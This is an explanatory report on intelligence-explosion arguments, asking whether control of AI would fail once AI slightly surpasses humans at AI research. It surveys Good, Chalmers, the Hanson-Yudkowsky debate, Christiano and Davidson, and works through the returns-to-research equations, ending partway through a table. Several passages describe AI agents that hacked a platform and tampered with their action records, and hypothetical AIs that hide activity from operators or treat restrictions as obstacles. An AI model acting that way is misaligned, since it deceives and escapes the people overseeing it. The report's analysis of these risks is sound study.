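# Would it be too late to control AI once it is slightly better than humans at AI research?

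## What does the argument claim, and where does it come from?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of AI progress in which AI systems take over AI research and make years of advances in months or less. Because of this possibility, some people who worry about the risks of AI argue that humans must know how to control advanced AI before any AI system becomes even slightly better than them at AI research. After that point, they argue, AI would improve too fast for anyone to stay in control of it.

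The idea that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion dates from the 1960s. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and that the leading companies aim to automate the rest of their research too. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. They consider an intelligence explosion possible and loss of control one of its dangers. This is a weaker claim than saying it would be too late to control AI once it is slightly better than humans at AI research.

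AI research consists partly of thinking and partly of running computers. A researcher has an idea, such as a change to how a model learns from its data, writes the code for it and tries it on a small model. If the small model improves, the researcher tries a bigger one. After many trials, the company puts the ideas that worked into a large training run, which can last three months or more. Tests, repairs and further training follow, and then the next round starts. The thinking part of this work is called *cognitive labour*. It includes having ideas, writing and debugging code, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and an AI system could in principle do all of it. The experiments and training runs also need *compute*, the hardware on which companies train models, run them and test ideas. A cleverer researcher can choose better experiments but still needs compute to run them.

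AI progress can come from better chips or from better software, meaning algorithms, data and code. The argument usually rests on software. A company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, as Chan and colleagues point out, whereas new chips and data centres take years. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* separately examines a *software intelligence explosion*, which software progress sustains while the amount of hardware stays constant.

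### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make".

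Good looked forward to this, and opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But the famous passage ends with a condition that many quotations leave out, which is that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Ajeya Cotra quotes the passage in full in a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Good was counting on the machine to solve the problem of control. In the modern argument, people need the solution first, because a machine that is not docile has no reason to supply it.

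Good also started from a machine far more intelligent than any human. The novelist and computer scientist Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, assumed only "greater-than-human intelligence", and the present argument assumes even less, a system slightly better than people at AI research alone. Steve Newman, a software engineer, states this version in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023) before disputing it. In this version, once an AI is "slightly better than us at AI design", it should be able to design an AI better than itself, and that second system can design its own successor.

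The lower threshold makes the argument more urgent, since a slightly superhuman system would arrive sooner than Good's machine. It also makes the argument harder to prove, because the system would still have to gain nearly all of the lead over people that Good's machine starts with, and it could do so only through the feedback loop.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He argues by induction that AI+ would lead to AI++. If every system can create a successor significantly more intelligent than itself, enough generations will produce AI++. The argument depends mainly on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent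 systems.

### The argument step by step

The case for a deadline runs as follows:

1. A slightly superhuman AI system can build an AI system better than itself.
2. Each improvement brings the next one sooner.
3. The climb from slightly to vastly superhuman therefore takes less time than people need to respond.
4. Earlier, weaker systems give people neither enough warning nor enough practice.
5. People must therefore secure control before AI becomes slightly superhuman.

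According to Step 1, if people could build the system, and the system is better than people at that job, it should be able to do something that people could not. This depends on running many copies of the system, because thousands of people work on a leading model, and one system that slightly outperforms the best of them adds about as much as one excellent hire. Chan and colleagues estimate that, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's, a single leading developer has enough compute to sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

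Step 2 adds a claim about pace, which a feedback loop alone does not guarantee. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses *recursive self-improvement* for any process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. He deliberately includes cases where the loop only multiplies the speed of progress, or where the gains fizzle out. Teachers train teachers, as Newman observes, and better chips run the software that designs chips, but neither of these familiar loops has led to runaway improvement.

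Chalmers gives a numerical example of the fizzling case, in which a 10 per cent increase in intelligence might yield only a 5 per cent increase at the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every system in that series builds a better one, as step 1 requires, but intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting point. *Takeoff speed: simple asymptotics in a toy model* quotes a passage about the opposite case, an AI that makes forty breakthroughs a year, or one every nine days. If each breakthrough makes the system 10 per cent faster, the gap between breakthroughs shrinks to about eight days, then to seven and a half, and the gaps never add up to more than about a hundred days, however many breakthroughs follow. The same passage describes a "critical mass" of ability, below which an advance brings modest benefits and above which any tiny improvement sets off the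 loop. Whether AI research would fizzle or accelerate in this way depends on the returns to research effort, meaning how much further progress each extra unit of effort produces.

Step 3 compares how long the climb from AI+ to AI++ will take with how long people need to respond. The induction is an argument that the climb will happen, and it doesn't establish either length of time. To argue that the climb will happen soon, Chalmers has to add that systems beyond human level will run on hardware much faster than the brain. The time people need depends on laboratories and governments, so a theory of intelligence can't determine it.

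Step 4 concerns what people could learn beforehand, which depends on the shape of *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that in a slow takeoff, the transformation would become obvious before it became dangerous, and engineers could test systems slightly below human level to see how they behave. Paul Christiano expects such a period, but Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that the world will get one. Bostrom writes of a fast takeoff in *Superintelligence* (2014), "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." Ord worries about a less extreme case, in which each new model is a much larger jump over the last and society never gets to learn from the damage that moderately powerful systems do.

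Weaker systems have already given some warnings. Chan and colleagues recount how OpenAI set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work separately on security tests in 2026. Agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Step 4 therefore has to mean that people will learn too little from such episodes, or learn it too late, rather than that weaker systems give no warning.

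Step 5 follows from the others only with two more assumptions. The first is that nothing halts the process partway. Chalmers qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", which include disasters, disinclination and active prevention. The second is that people cannot work out how to control AI while it is improving, even with help from the same systems that are speeding up the process. Chan and colleagues allow that AI could accelerate safety research as well. If both assumptions hold, work on control has to start well ahead of the deadline. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the general point in *Human Compatible* (2019) with the example of an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. He argues that nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a defence, because nobody can say in advance how long it would take to build.

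### What "slightly superhuman" and "too fast" can mean

An AI system may be better than people at some research tasks and worse at others. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a milestone called the "Automated Coder" in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such a system might still be poor at choosing which experiments to run. Newman gives a rough rule for how much partial automation helps. When AI handles half the tasks at human level, people can move to the other half, which is loosely like doubling the staff. At 90 per cent, it is like having ten times the staff. At 100 per cent, the number of people stops mattering, and the supply of chips sets the limit.

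In the numbered steps, *slightly superhuman* means marginally better than the best human researchers at AI research as a whole. Being better at a few tasks cannot be the point of no return, because AI systems already are and people still direct the research. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems have beaten human experts at a problem in AI safety research, and in some situations they predict more accurately which research ideas will work. But GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers complete in hours or days.

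When the feedback loop starts also depends on how much the AI costs to run. An AI that outperforms the best researcher but costs more than a whole team of researchers would change little. But if an AI were slightly worse than the best researcher at a hundredth of the price, a company could run many copies without rest. Together they might start the feedback loop before any single copy was superhuman, and anyone watching only for an AI that beats the best human could miss it.

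Estimates of "too fast" vary even more. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* described a "hard takeoff" that might last less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors, and a "soft" one that takes years. Bostrom defines a fast takeoff as lasting minutes, hours or days, and a moderate one as lasting months or years. Chalmers takes "soon after" to mean "within decades" to be on the safe side, though he considers "within years" reasonable.

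Whether the climb is too fast depends on what people would have to do in that time. Engineers can shut down a misbehaving program in minutes if they notice it. A company may need weeks to test a new model, and a legislature may need years to pass a law. A climb of eighteen months would leave time for many shutdowns and tests but very little legislation. Someone who expects the climb to take two days and someone who expects two years can therefore both accept step 3. The two-year version requires much less rapid technical progress, but its defenders have to show that the response people need takes longer than two years.

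### Faster research, an explosion and loss of control

Suppose a laboratory's software becomes twice as efficient every twelve months. Then AI systems take over the coding, and a doubling takes eight months. If each later doubling also takes eight months, research is moving at a faster but constant pace, so it is not accelerating.

Now suppose that each doubling takes 2 per cent less time than the one before, although the laboratory hires nobody and buys no chips. This is *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps getting faster with no growth in human researchers or compute. The acceleration here is gradual, and ten years later a doubling still takes about five and a half months. An intelligence explosion needs much stronger feedback. If each doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the last, the laboratory completes ten doublings in just under three years. The next five, which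 would take five years at the original pace, take less than three months. Physical limits must eventually stop this acceleration, though perhaps only after a great deal of progress.

Even this laboratory might keep control, either because its managers keep and use the power to pause the work or because its systems reliably do what the managers want. Control fails only if the systems act against their developers' intentions and the people in charge cannot detect or stop this. An explosion makes that more likely. Chan and colleagues warn that as people drop out of the research, they lose the opportunity and the expertise to find problems, and that a system with the wrong aims could corrupt the development of its successors.

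Control can also fail without an intelligence explosion. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems smarter than people could threaten human survival whether or not rapid self-improvement produced them. A company that gradually handed its research, security and decisions to systems it did not understand could lose control over the course of a decade, while each doubling still took twelve months.

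## Would research speed up suddenly or gradually as AI nears human level?

If AI speeds up AI research, the pace might hardly change until AI can do the research without people, and then jump. Or it might rise over several years, as AI takes over one task after another. A gradual rise would give people more warning and more practice before AI overtakes them.

The detailed argument about whether research would speed up suddenly or gradually began in late 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson debated it in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky expected a sudden speedup, and his best-known illustration comes from nuclear physics.

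### Yudkowsky's nuclear pile

On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. Physicists write *k* for the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If k is below 1, each round of fissions is smaller than the last and the reaction dies away, but above 1 it grows until something stops it. Each new layer of bricks raised k, because neutrons had more chances to hit an atom before leaving the pile. Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between layers 56 and 57.

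With layer 57 in place, the team held the reaction down with rods that absorb neutrons, then pulled the last rod out a little at a time. After each pull, the radiation rose and levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the radiation would keep climbing. With k at 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes until he ended the experiment 28 minutes later.

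In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, a post from November 2008, Yudkowsky compared this pile with one where k, the average number of further fissions each fission sets off, was 0.9994. The two piles might differ by only a single brick or a few inches of rod. But a fission in the weaker pile leads to about 1,700 fissions on average before the chain dies out, and in the stronger pile there is no such limit. Anyone who assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56 would have put the university's students in danger. For AI, the counterpart of k is the number of further improvements that each improvement sets off. Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact. A neutron does the same thing every time, whereas an AI would have to find a new improvement each time.

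Yudkowsky expected a threshold in AI because a system that improved itself could also become better at making improvements. Natural selection produced cats, but cats did not make natural selection work any better. Each scientific discovery helps people make the next, but scientists still have the same kind of brain as the first farmers. An AI that understood its own design could improve the part of itself that does the redesigning. A weak system would gain nothing from this freedom, just as a chimpanzee would gain nothing from being allowed to redesign its own brain. In a strong enough system, each gain would help to produce the next. Yudkowsky therefore expected a curve that is "either flat (below a certain threshold) or FOOM (above that threshold)", "foom" being the debaters' word for sudden, runaway improvement.

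### Hanson's objections

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. The company plans to keep improving them in secret until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what evidence would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson thought that the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying such a loop of self-improvement. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart had understood earlier than almost anyone how much computers could do, and he had a skilled team working on the right loop. But in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed.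 Hanson's explanation was that making a tool effective usually takes thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky found the comparison between a computer mouse and a self-improving AI astonishing. Engelbart's tools didn't change their users' brains, so his failure is weak evidence about a loop that also improves the researcher. But this reply doesn't refute Hanson's explanation. If AI progress consists of thousands of small improvements, a slightly better researcher inside one company still has to find them one by one, while everyone else is finding others.

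Hanson also tested Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the improver matter most, the largest accelerations should have followed such changes. In his reading, the last three large jumps in growth came with the first humans, farming and industry, and were of similar size. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and their writing did little to improve farming. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Yudkowsky answered that he had never meant to predict economic growth. He wanted to measure how quickly new designs accumulate, which need not show in population or output. That distinction is reasonable, but it leaves very little historical evidence that could count against his theory.

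In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson granted that the ability to redesign minds would be new, but argued that it was unlikely to raise the growth rate greatly, suddenly and permanently unless there was some special reason to expect it to. Dozens of factors affecting growth have come and gone over the last few million years, and only three events have had that effect. Yudkowsky believed he had given such a reason, so this base rate could not settle their disagreement.

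Hanson's gradual transition would still be fast. He guessed that the world economy might end up doubling every week to every month. But he doubted that one project, starting with a tiny share of the world's resources, could quickly get far ahead of everyone else. Astral Codex Ten compares his picture to the Industrial Revolution, in which many inventors built on each other's work and gears led to steam engines, then railways.

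A commenter on the post about the pile raised a problem that neither debater had solved. Fermi had a precise theory that he could test by experiment and use to predict the layer at which the change would come. Hanson was extrapolating from a few historical events, and Yudkowsky had not yet produced a mathematical model.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky tried to set out what such a theory would have to contain. Its central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much thinking a system gets back when it spends its thinking on getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. He described three possible outcomes, depending on whether this return, k, is below 1, slightly above 1 or far above 1.

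In the "intelligence fizzle" scenario, each further gain takes exponentially more work. Suppose the gain is the base-2 logarithm of the work put in. An AI that puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself gains about 10. If it then adds those 10 units to the work, the gain rises by only about a seventieth of a unit, and self-improvement practically stops. Here a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only a little more than one, and building them would not be worth the money.

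In an "intelligence combustion", AI systems gradually take over a larger share of the world's thinking, and growth speeds up smoothly. The upheaval is unprecedented, but people have some chance to react. This is roughly Hanson's view, although Yudkowsky noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. In an "intelligence explosion", the first system with sustainable returns improves itself enormously before anyone has to build a new chip factory, for example by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing time on other computers.

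The last case depends on the late neutrons in the Chicago pile, the roughly 0.6 per cent that came out when the products of fission decayed. Without them k was only 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as they arrived. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. Growth continues once the threshold is crossed, but its speed depends largely on the delay in the feedback loop. AI improvements that need new factories are like the late neutrons, while software improvements are more like the immediate ones.

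The pile is also an example of people keeping control after growth passes the threshold, since Fermi could still stop the reaction after 28 minutes above it, long enough for fourteen doublings, or a roughly 16,000-fold increase. Yudkowsky gave two reasons why people might not be able to do the same with AI. The first is that Fermi understood uranium far better than anyone understands the ways a mind could be designed. The second is that an AI may treat a restriction as an obstacle to get round, which the pile could not do.

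Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence that the returns are high. If each gain in intelligence had been exponentially harder than the last, natural selection should have taken far longer over the later steps than the earlier ones. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. People have also developed agriculture, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its gains to improve its own equivalent of a brain, so Yudkowsky expected its growth to be much steeper than humanity's.

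Yudkowsky admitted in a footnote that the comparison of intervals was "incredibly oversimplified". The fossils also show at most that returns did not collapse on the way up to human level, while the argument here concerns progress beyond it. And they record a process that changes genes blindly instead of redesigning a system on purpose. Yudkowsky treated the size of the returns as an open problem and said he was not arguing by analogy from the nuclear pile.

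### Mediocre before great

The most influential reply to the idea of a threshold is *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano argues that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than to build the thing itself. Someone will therefore build a slightly worse version of any very powerful AI first, and that version would already transform the world. Likewise, AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. By the time AI overtakes the best human researchers, those researchers will have been working with less capable AI for some time, and research will already be moving fast.

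Christiano predicted a "slow takeoff", which he defined as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling needs growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent now, so even a slow takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history. He also pointed out that AI would have a larger effect on the world sooner in a slow takeoff, because the weaker systems that precede powerful ones would matter more.

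He also responded to the argument that human evolution suggests a threshold, since humans have achieved vastly more than chimpanzees with similar brains. Natural selection didn't favor chimpanzees for being useful, he argued, but engineers do try to make AI useful. If some general ability is very valuable, they will build an early, clumsy form of it as soon as they can.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange, Yudkowsky criticised Christiano's essay passage by passage. He accepted that there would be precursors but denied that they would matter much. An hour before the Chicago pile went critical, it was almost critical and produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not machines that flew at a fifth of its speed. A chimpanzee has perhaps 95 per cent of what makes a human brain work, but far less than 10 per cent of the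 human effect on the environment. Yudkowsky also objected that "mediocre before great" does not specify how long before, and he thought the interval might be a month or even an hour.

One of his examples is an AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing from its operators, and a successor that can hide all of it. The difference in ability is small, but only the first system has a reason to behave well, since its operators would catch it if it didn't. Operators could therefore see years of good behaviour suddenly end, even though the AI's abilities had improved smoothly. Slow progress in ability would give people time to experiment, but the experiments might not show them what they needed to know.

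Some technologies have developed gradually and others suddenly. The first steam engines could only pump water, and about a century of improvements passed before one could pull a train. No one built an atomic bomb with a tenth of the power a year before the first one. Neither example shows which pattern AI research by AI would follow, so the argument about precedents tends to repeat itself without being settled.

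In 2022, Christiano raised a more specific objection. He thought that k was probably above 1 already, or would be long before takeoff, and that nobody would notice when it crossed. A loop can be self-sustaining and still contribute very little compared with thousands of human researchers. The more important threshold is when the AI's contribution equals theirs, and by definition the two are then making progress at about the same pace. If AI systems had been much faster, they would have overtaken people earlier. He concluded that one can forecast the speed of takeoff from the speed of AI progress while people are still driving it, and that this leaves little chance of a takeoff lasting only weeks. He also made a testable prediction that when AI is doubling the pace of AI research, similar systems should be earning at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year in other work.

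His argument about overtaking is strong if AI ability rises smoothly, but weaker if it rises in steps, because a company might then go straight from a model that is clearly slower than its researchers to one that is clearly faster.

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra argued that AI would take over research gradually, rejecting the common picture in which people do all the research until a superintelligence arrives and does all of it instead. Researchers were already using language models for small tasks, and when ChatGPT went down for six hours, one researcher she knew put off coding until it came back. In her view, each generation of models would do more of the work and help produce the next one faster. The intelligence explosion that Good described could therefore begin well before any system was better than people at research, and by the time one was, weaker systems might already have sped research up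 enormously.

Events since then have supported Christiano and Cotra on one point. AI systems already write most of the leading companies' code while people still direct the research, so a period of mediocre self-improvement has arrived, and it has lasted far longer than a month. *Lossy self-improvement*, a post on the blog Interconnects, treats this as normal. It accepts that AI tools are abruptly changing engineering and research jobs but denies that a fast takeoff follows. However, all the experience so far comes from below any threshold for an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues believe that the productivity gains from automation are still too small to trigger one, but that gains from newer systems are probably getting close.

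### Millions of copies

A newer reason to expect a jump is that AI can be copied. A human researcher needs more than twenty years of upbringing and education, but once a company has trained one AI system that can do a researcher's job, it can start as many copies as its computers can run, all on the same day.

Chan and colleagues reach their figure of at least millions of researchers by a short calculation. Language models work in *tokens*, pieces of text that are on average a little shorter than a word. OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. To find out how many tokens make up a day's research, the group used a set of AI research tasks on which models had worked for up to eight hours. The models produced 5 × 10^5 tokens on average. Dividing the first number by the second gives

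10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7,

or the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The group allows for an error of about ten times in either direction in the number of tokens per day of research, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ thousands.

The weakest point of the calculation is its assumption that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as a present one. Companies often get better results by letting a model think for longer, which uses more tokens. If a day of expert research took a hundred times as many tokens, the 20 million would shrink to 200,000. The cost would have to be 4,000 times higher to bring the number down to 5,000, about the size of a large human research staff. The estimate also assumes that the company devotes all of its capacity to research and none to customers. Even so, the estimate could contain several large errors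 and the number would still exceed the size of a large human research staff.

The workforce would also keep growing without any new hardware. The price of a given level of performance from a language model has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a fixed budget would pay for a hundred times as many AI researchers after between eight months and just over two years. Better chips explain part of the fall in price, so a hundredfold increase would take longer with constant hardware. According to Chan and colleagues, the number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold.

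Twenty million researchers would not make discoveries thousands of times as fast as several thousand do, because many would duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results, and all would share the same computers for their experiments. But the number of researchers clearly matters. Chan and colleagues expect that progress would slow dramatically if today's companies had a tenth of their staff.

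Copying AI systems would not by itself cause a sudden jump in the speed of research. Companies can already run vast numbers of weaker systems, but this does not speed up research a thousandfold, because people must still choose the experiments if the systems cannot choose good ones. The jump would come when AI systems could do the last jobs that still needed people. How sharp it would be depends on how research speeds up while people still do a shrinking share of the work.

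### The arithmetic of partial automation

Newman compared partial automation to hiring more staff. Computer scientists have a similar rule, called Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a job can save no more time than that part used to take. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, working one step at a time, and AI can do its share instantly. If AI can do half of the work, people still need 50 days, so the project goes twice as fast. In general, if AI does a fraction *f* of the work, the speed-up is 1/(1 − *f*).

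| Share of the work that AI does | Days left for people | Speed-up if AI's share takes no time | Speed-up if AI is ten times as fast as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 1 | 100 times | 9.2 times |
| 100% | 0 | no limit | 10 times |

Research would speed up noticeably before AI could do all of it, as Christiano and Cotra expect, but the largest gains would come last, as Yudkowsky expects. A laboratory that has automated 90 per cent of its work could be up to ten times as fast while people still do the remaining tenth, and everyone there would notice. In a project that would take people 100 days, automating the first half of the work saves 50 days and doubles the speed. Going from 90 to 99 per cent saves only nine days, but it makes the work ten times faster because the project then takes one day instead of ten.

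Suppose that AI now does half of the work and takes over one more percentage point every month. The speed-up takes 40 months to rise from 2x to 10x, but only nine more to reach 100x. AI's abilities improve at a steady rate throughout, yet anyone who predicted the fourth year from the first three would greatly underestimate the speed-up. The final acceleration would be gentler if the last tasks were the hardest to automate, which seems likely, since companies presumably automate the easy ones first. It would be sharper if a single new model could take over several of the remaining tasks at once.

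The size of the jump depends on how fast AI does the automated work, as the last column of the table shows. If AI does its share only ten times as fast as people, going from 99 to 100 per cent automation barely speeds up research, because by then the AI's own working time is the main limit. The table shows a sudden jump at the end only if AI works so much faster than people that its share takes almost no time.

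The formula for the speed-up also gives the length of a chain reaction in a pile below the threshold. At a k of 0.5, each fission leads to two fissions in total, counting itself. At 0.9 the total is ten, and at 0.99 it is a hundred. The pile therefore shows clear signs that it is nearing the threshold, and Fermi read them from his instruments every time he pulled out the rod. These signs were useful to him because he had a theory he could use to calculate how much further to pull it. A company can likewise measure how much of its research AI does and how fast the research is going, but it has no comparable theory of how much AI must improve to take over the rest.

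### A continuous takeoff of a few years

In 2023 Tom Davidson, one of Chan's co-authors, built partial automation into a model of the whole takeoff. In the model, an AI system's ability depends mainly on the compute used to train it, with an allowance for better algorithms. As AI becomes able to do more tasks, it speeds up the research that improves both chips and algorithms, so progress accelerates without any sudden jumps. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* credits the researcher Carl Shulman with many of the core ideas, and members of the research group Epoch turned the model into a program that others could run with their own assumptions.

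*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, summarises Davidson's main prediction that it would take about three years to get from AI that can do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year. The percentages refer to what AI could readily do, and companies might be much slower to use it. Davidson was far from certain how long the takeoff would last. Even assuming continuous progress, he put the probability that it would take less than one year at about 15 per cent, and less than five years at about 60 per cent.

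The period is so short because AI that can do every job may not be much harder to develop than AI that can do a fifth of them, and by the time AI can do a fifth, it is probably already improving very quickly. The post on Astral Codex Ten compares the result to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but dangerously steep.

Davidson's model matches the order of events Christiano predicted. Weaker systems transform a large part of the economy first, research is already fast when AI reaches human level, and no single discovery triggers the acceleration. The model also produces much of the speed Yudkowsky predicted, though without his threshold, because AI goes from human level to well beyond it in less than a year. The claim that control has to come first depends on this last stretch. On Davidson's central estimate, a legislature that began work on a law when AI could do a fifth of all jobs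 would have about three years before AI could do the rest. If it waited until AI could do everything people can, it would have less than a year before the systems were far ahead of people.

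## How do returns to cognitive labour decide whether progress speeds up or slows down?

Replacing people with AI can speed up research only until there are no people left to replace. After that, the AI systems are improving the software they run on. Each improvement enlarges the AI workforce but also makes the next improvement harder to find. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

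Forethought illustrates this with a computer that can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the computer can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows down because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles.

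Now suppose the second doubling requires only three papers and the third four and a half. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. Ideas are still getting harder to find, but the workforce is growing faster than the difficulty. If the number of papers required exactly doubled each time, every doubling would take two months.

### The growth equation

Most models of automated AI research use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Jones wanted to explain why economies had grown at a steady rate although the number of researchers kept rising. For AI software, the equation is

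dA/dt = c × E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of the software. If A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A is rising, E is the amount of research labour, and c is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, and it takes four times as many to double the speed. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains that in manufacturing, twice the workers and machines can always produce twice the goods by doing the same thing twice, whereas making the same discovery twice adds almost nothing.

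The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides of the equation by A, which gives the growth rate, or the percentage by which software improves in a given time:

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

If β were 0, a research staff of constant size could keep software improving by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the growth rate halves every time the software doubles, unless the staff grows. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that steady growth in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research, so β is well above 0 in those industries.

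While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies hire. Full automation ties E to A. If better software halves the compute that each AI researcher needs, a company with a fixed number of chips can run twice as many of them. E is then proportional to A, and replacing E with A in the equation gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and progress accelerates. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant and every doubling takes the same time. If λ is smaller than β, each doubling takes longer than the one before. Forethought calls this last outcome a fizzle, although the software never stops improving in this equation.

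### What r measures

The ratio λ/β is what Chan and colleagues and many others call r, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. The total matters because, as Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, today's software builds on all the work people have ever put into it. A company that doubles its staff overnight therefore doesn't have software twice as good the next morning. By this measure, 200 people working for a year count as twice as much effort as 100 people over the same period.

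The two definitions agree when research effort grows at a steady percentage. The growth rate of A can then stay constant only if E^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, which requires A to grow λ/β times as fast as E. If r is 2, software doubles twice each time research effort doubles. Researchers can use this relationship to estimate r before AI takes over, from data from the years when people did all the work.

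In this report, r always has its usual meaning, λ/β, but Ord's paper uses r for 1 + λ − β, the whole exponent of A in the equation for dA/dt after automation. Both are above 1 when progress accelerates and below 1 when it slows. They are equal when β is 1, but if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.36, r is 1.39 in the usual sense and 1.14 in Ord's.

Cunningham and colleagues also use the whole exponent, which they split into two feedback loops. A 1 per cent improvement in software directly changes the speed of further progress by (1 − β) per cent, because ideas have become harder or easier to find. The improvement also enlarges the AI workforce, which adds another λ per cent. If the total is more than 1 per cent, the acceleration is self-sustaining.

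### How long a 256-fold improvement would take

We can express these exponents in months by asking how long it would take to make the software 256 times as efficient (eight doublings) if AI had just taken over all the research and the company's stock of chips stayed constant. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

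Suppose also that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues give as roughly the recent pace. They use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, the averages of estimates for three fields of AI from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The difference between the exponents is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes about 76 per cent as long. The total for eight doublings is

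4.5 × (1 − 0.76^8) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The same calculation with other exponents gives very different results. The last column shows the results if research also becomes ten times as fast the moment AI takes it over. This *initial speed-up* changes only the constant in the equation, so every doubling takes a tenth of the time.

| λ | β | r | Length of the eighth doubling | Time for all eight | Time for all eight with a tenfold initial speed-up |
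|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 3 weeks | 17 months | 1.7 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 5 weeks | 20 months | 2.0 months |
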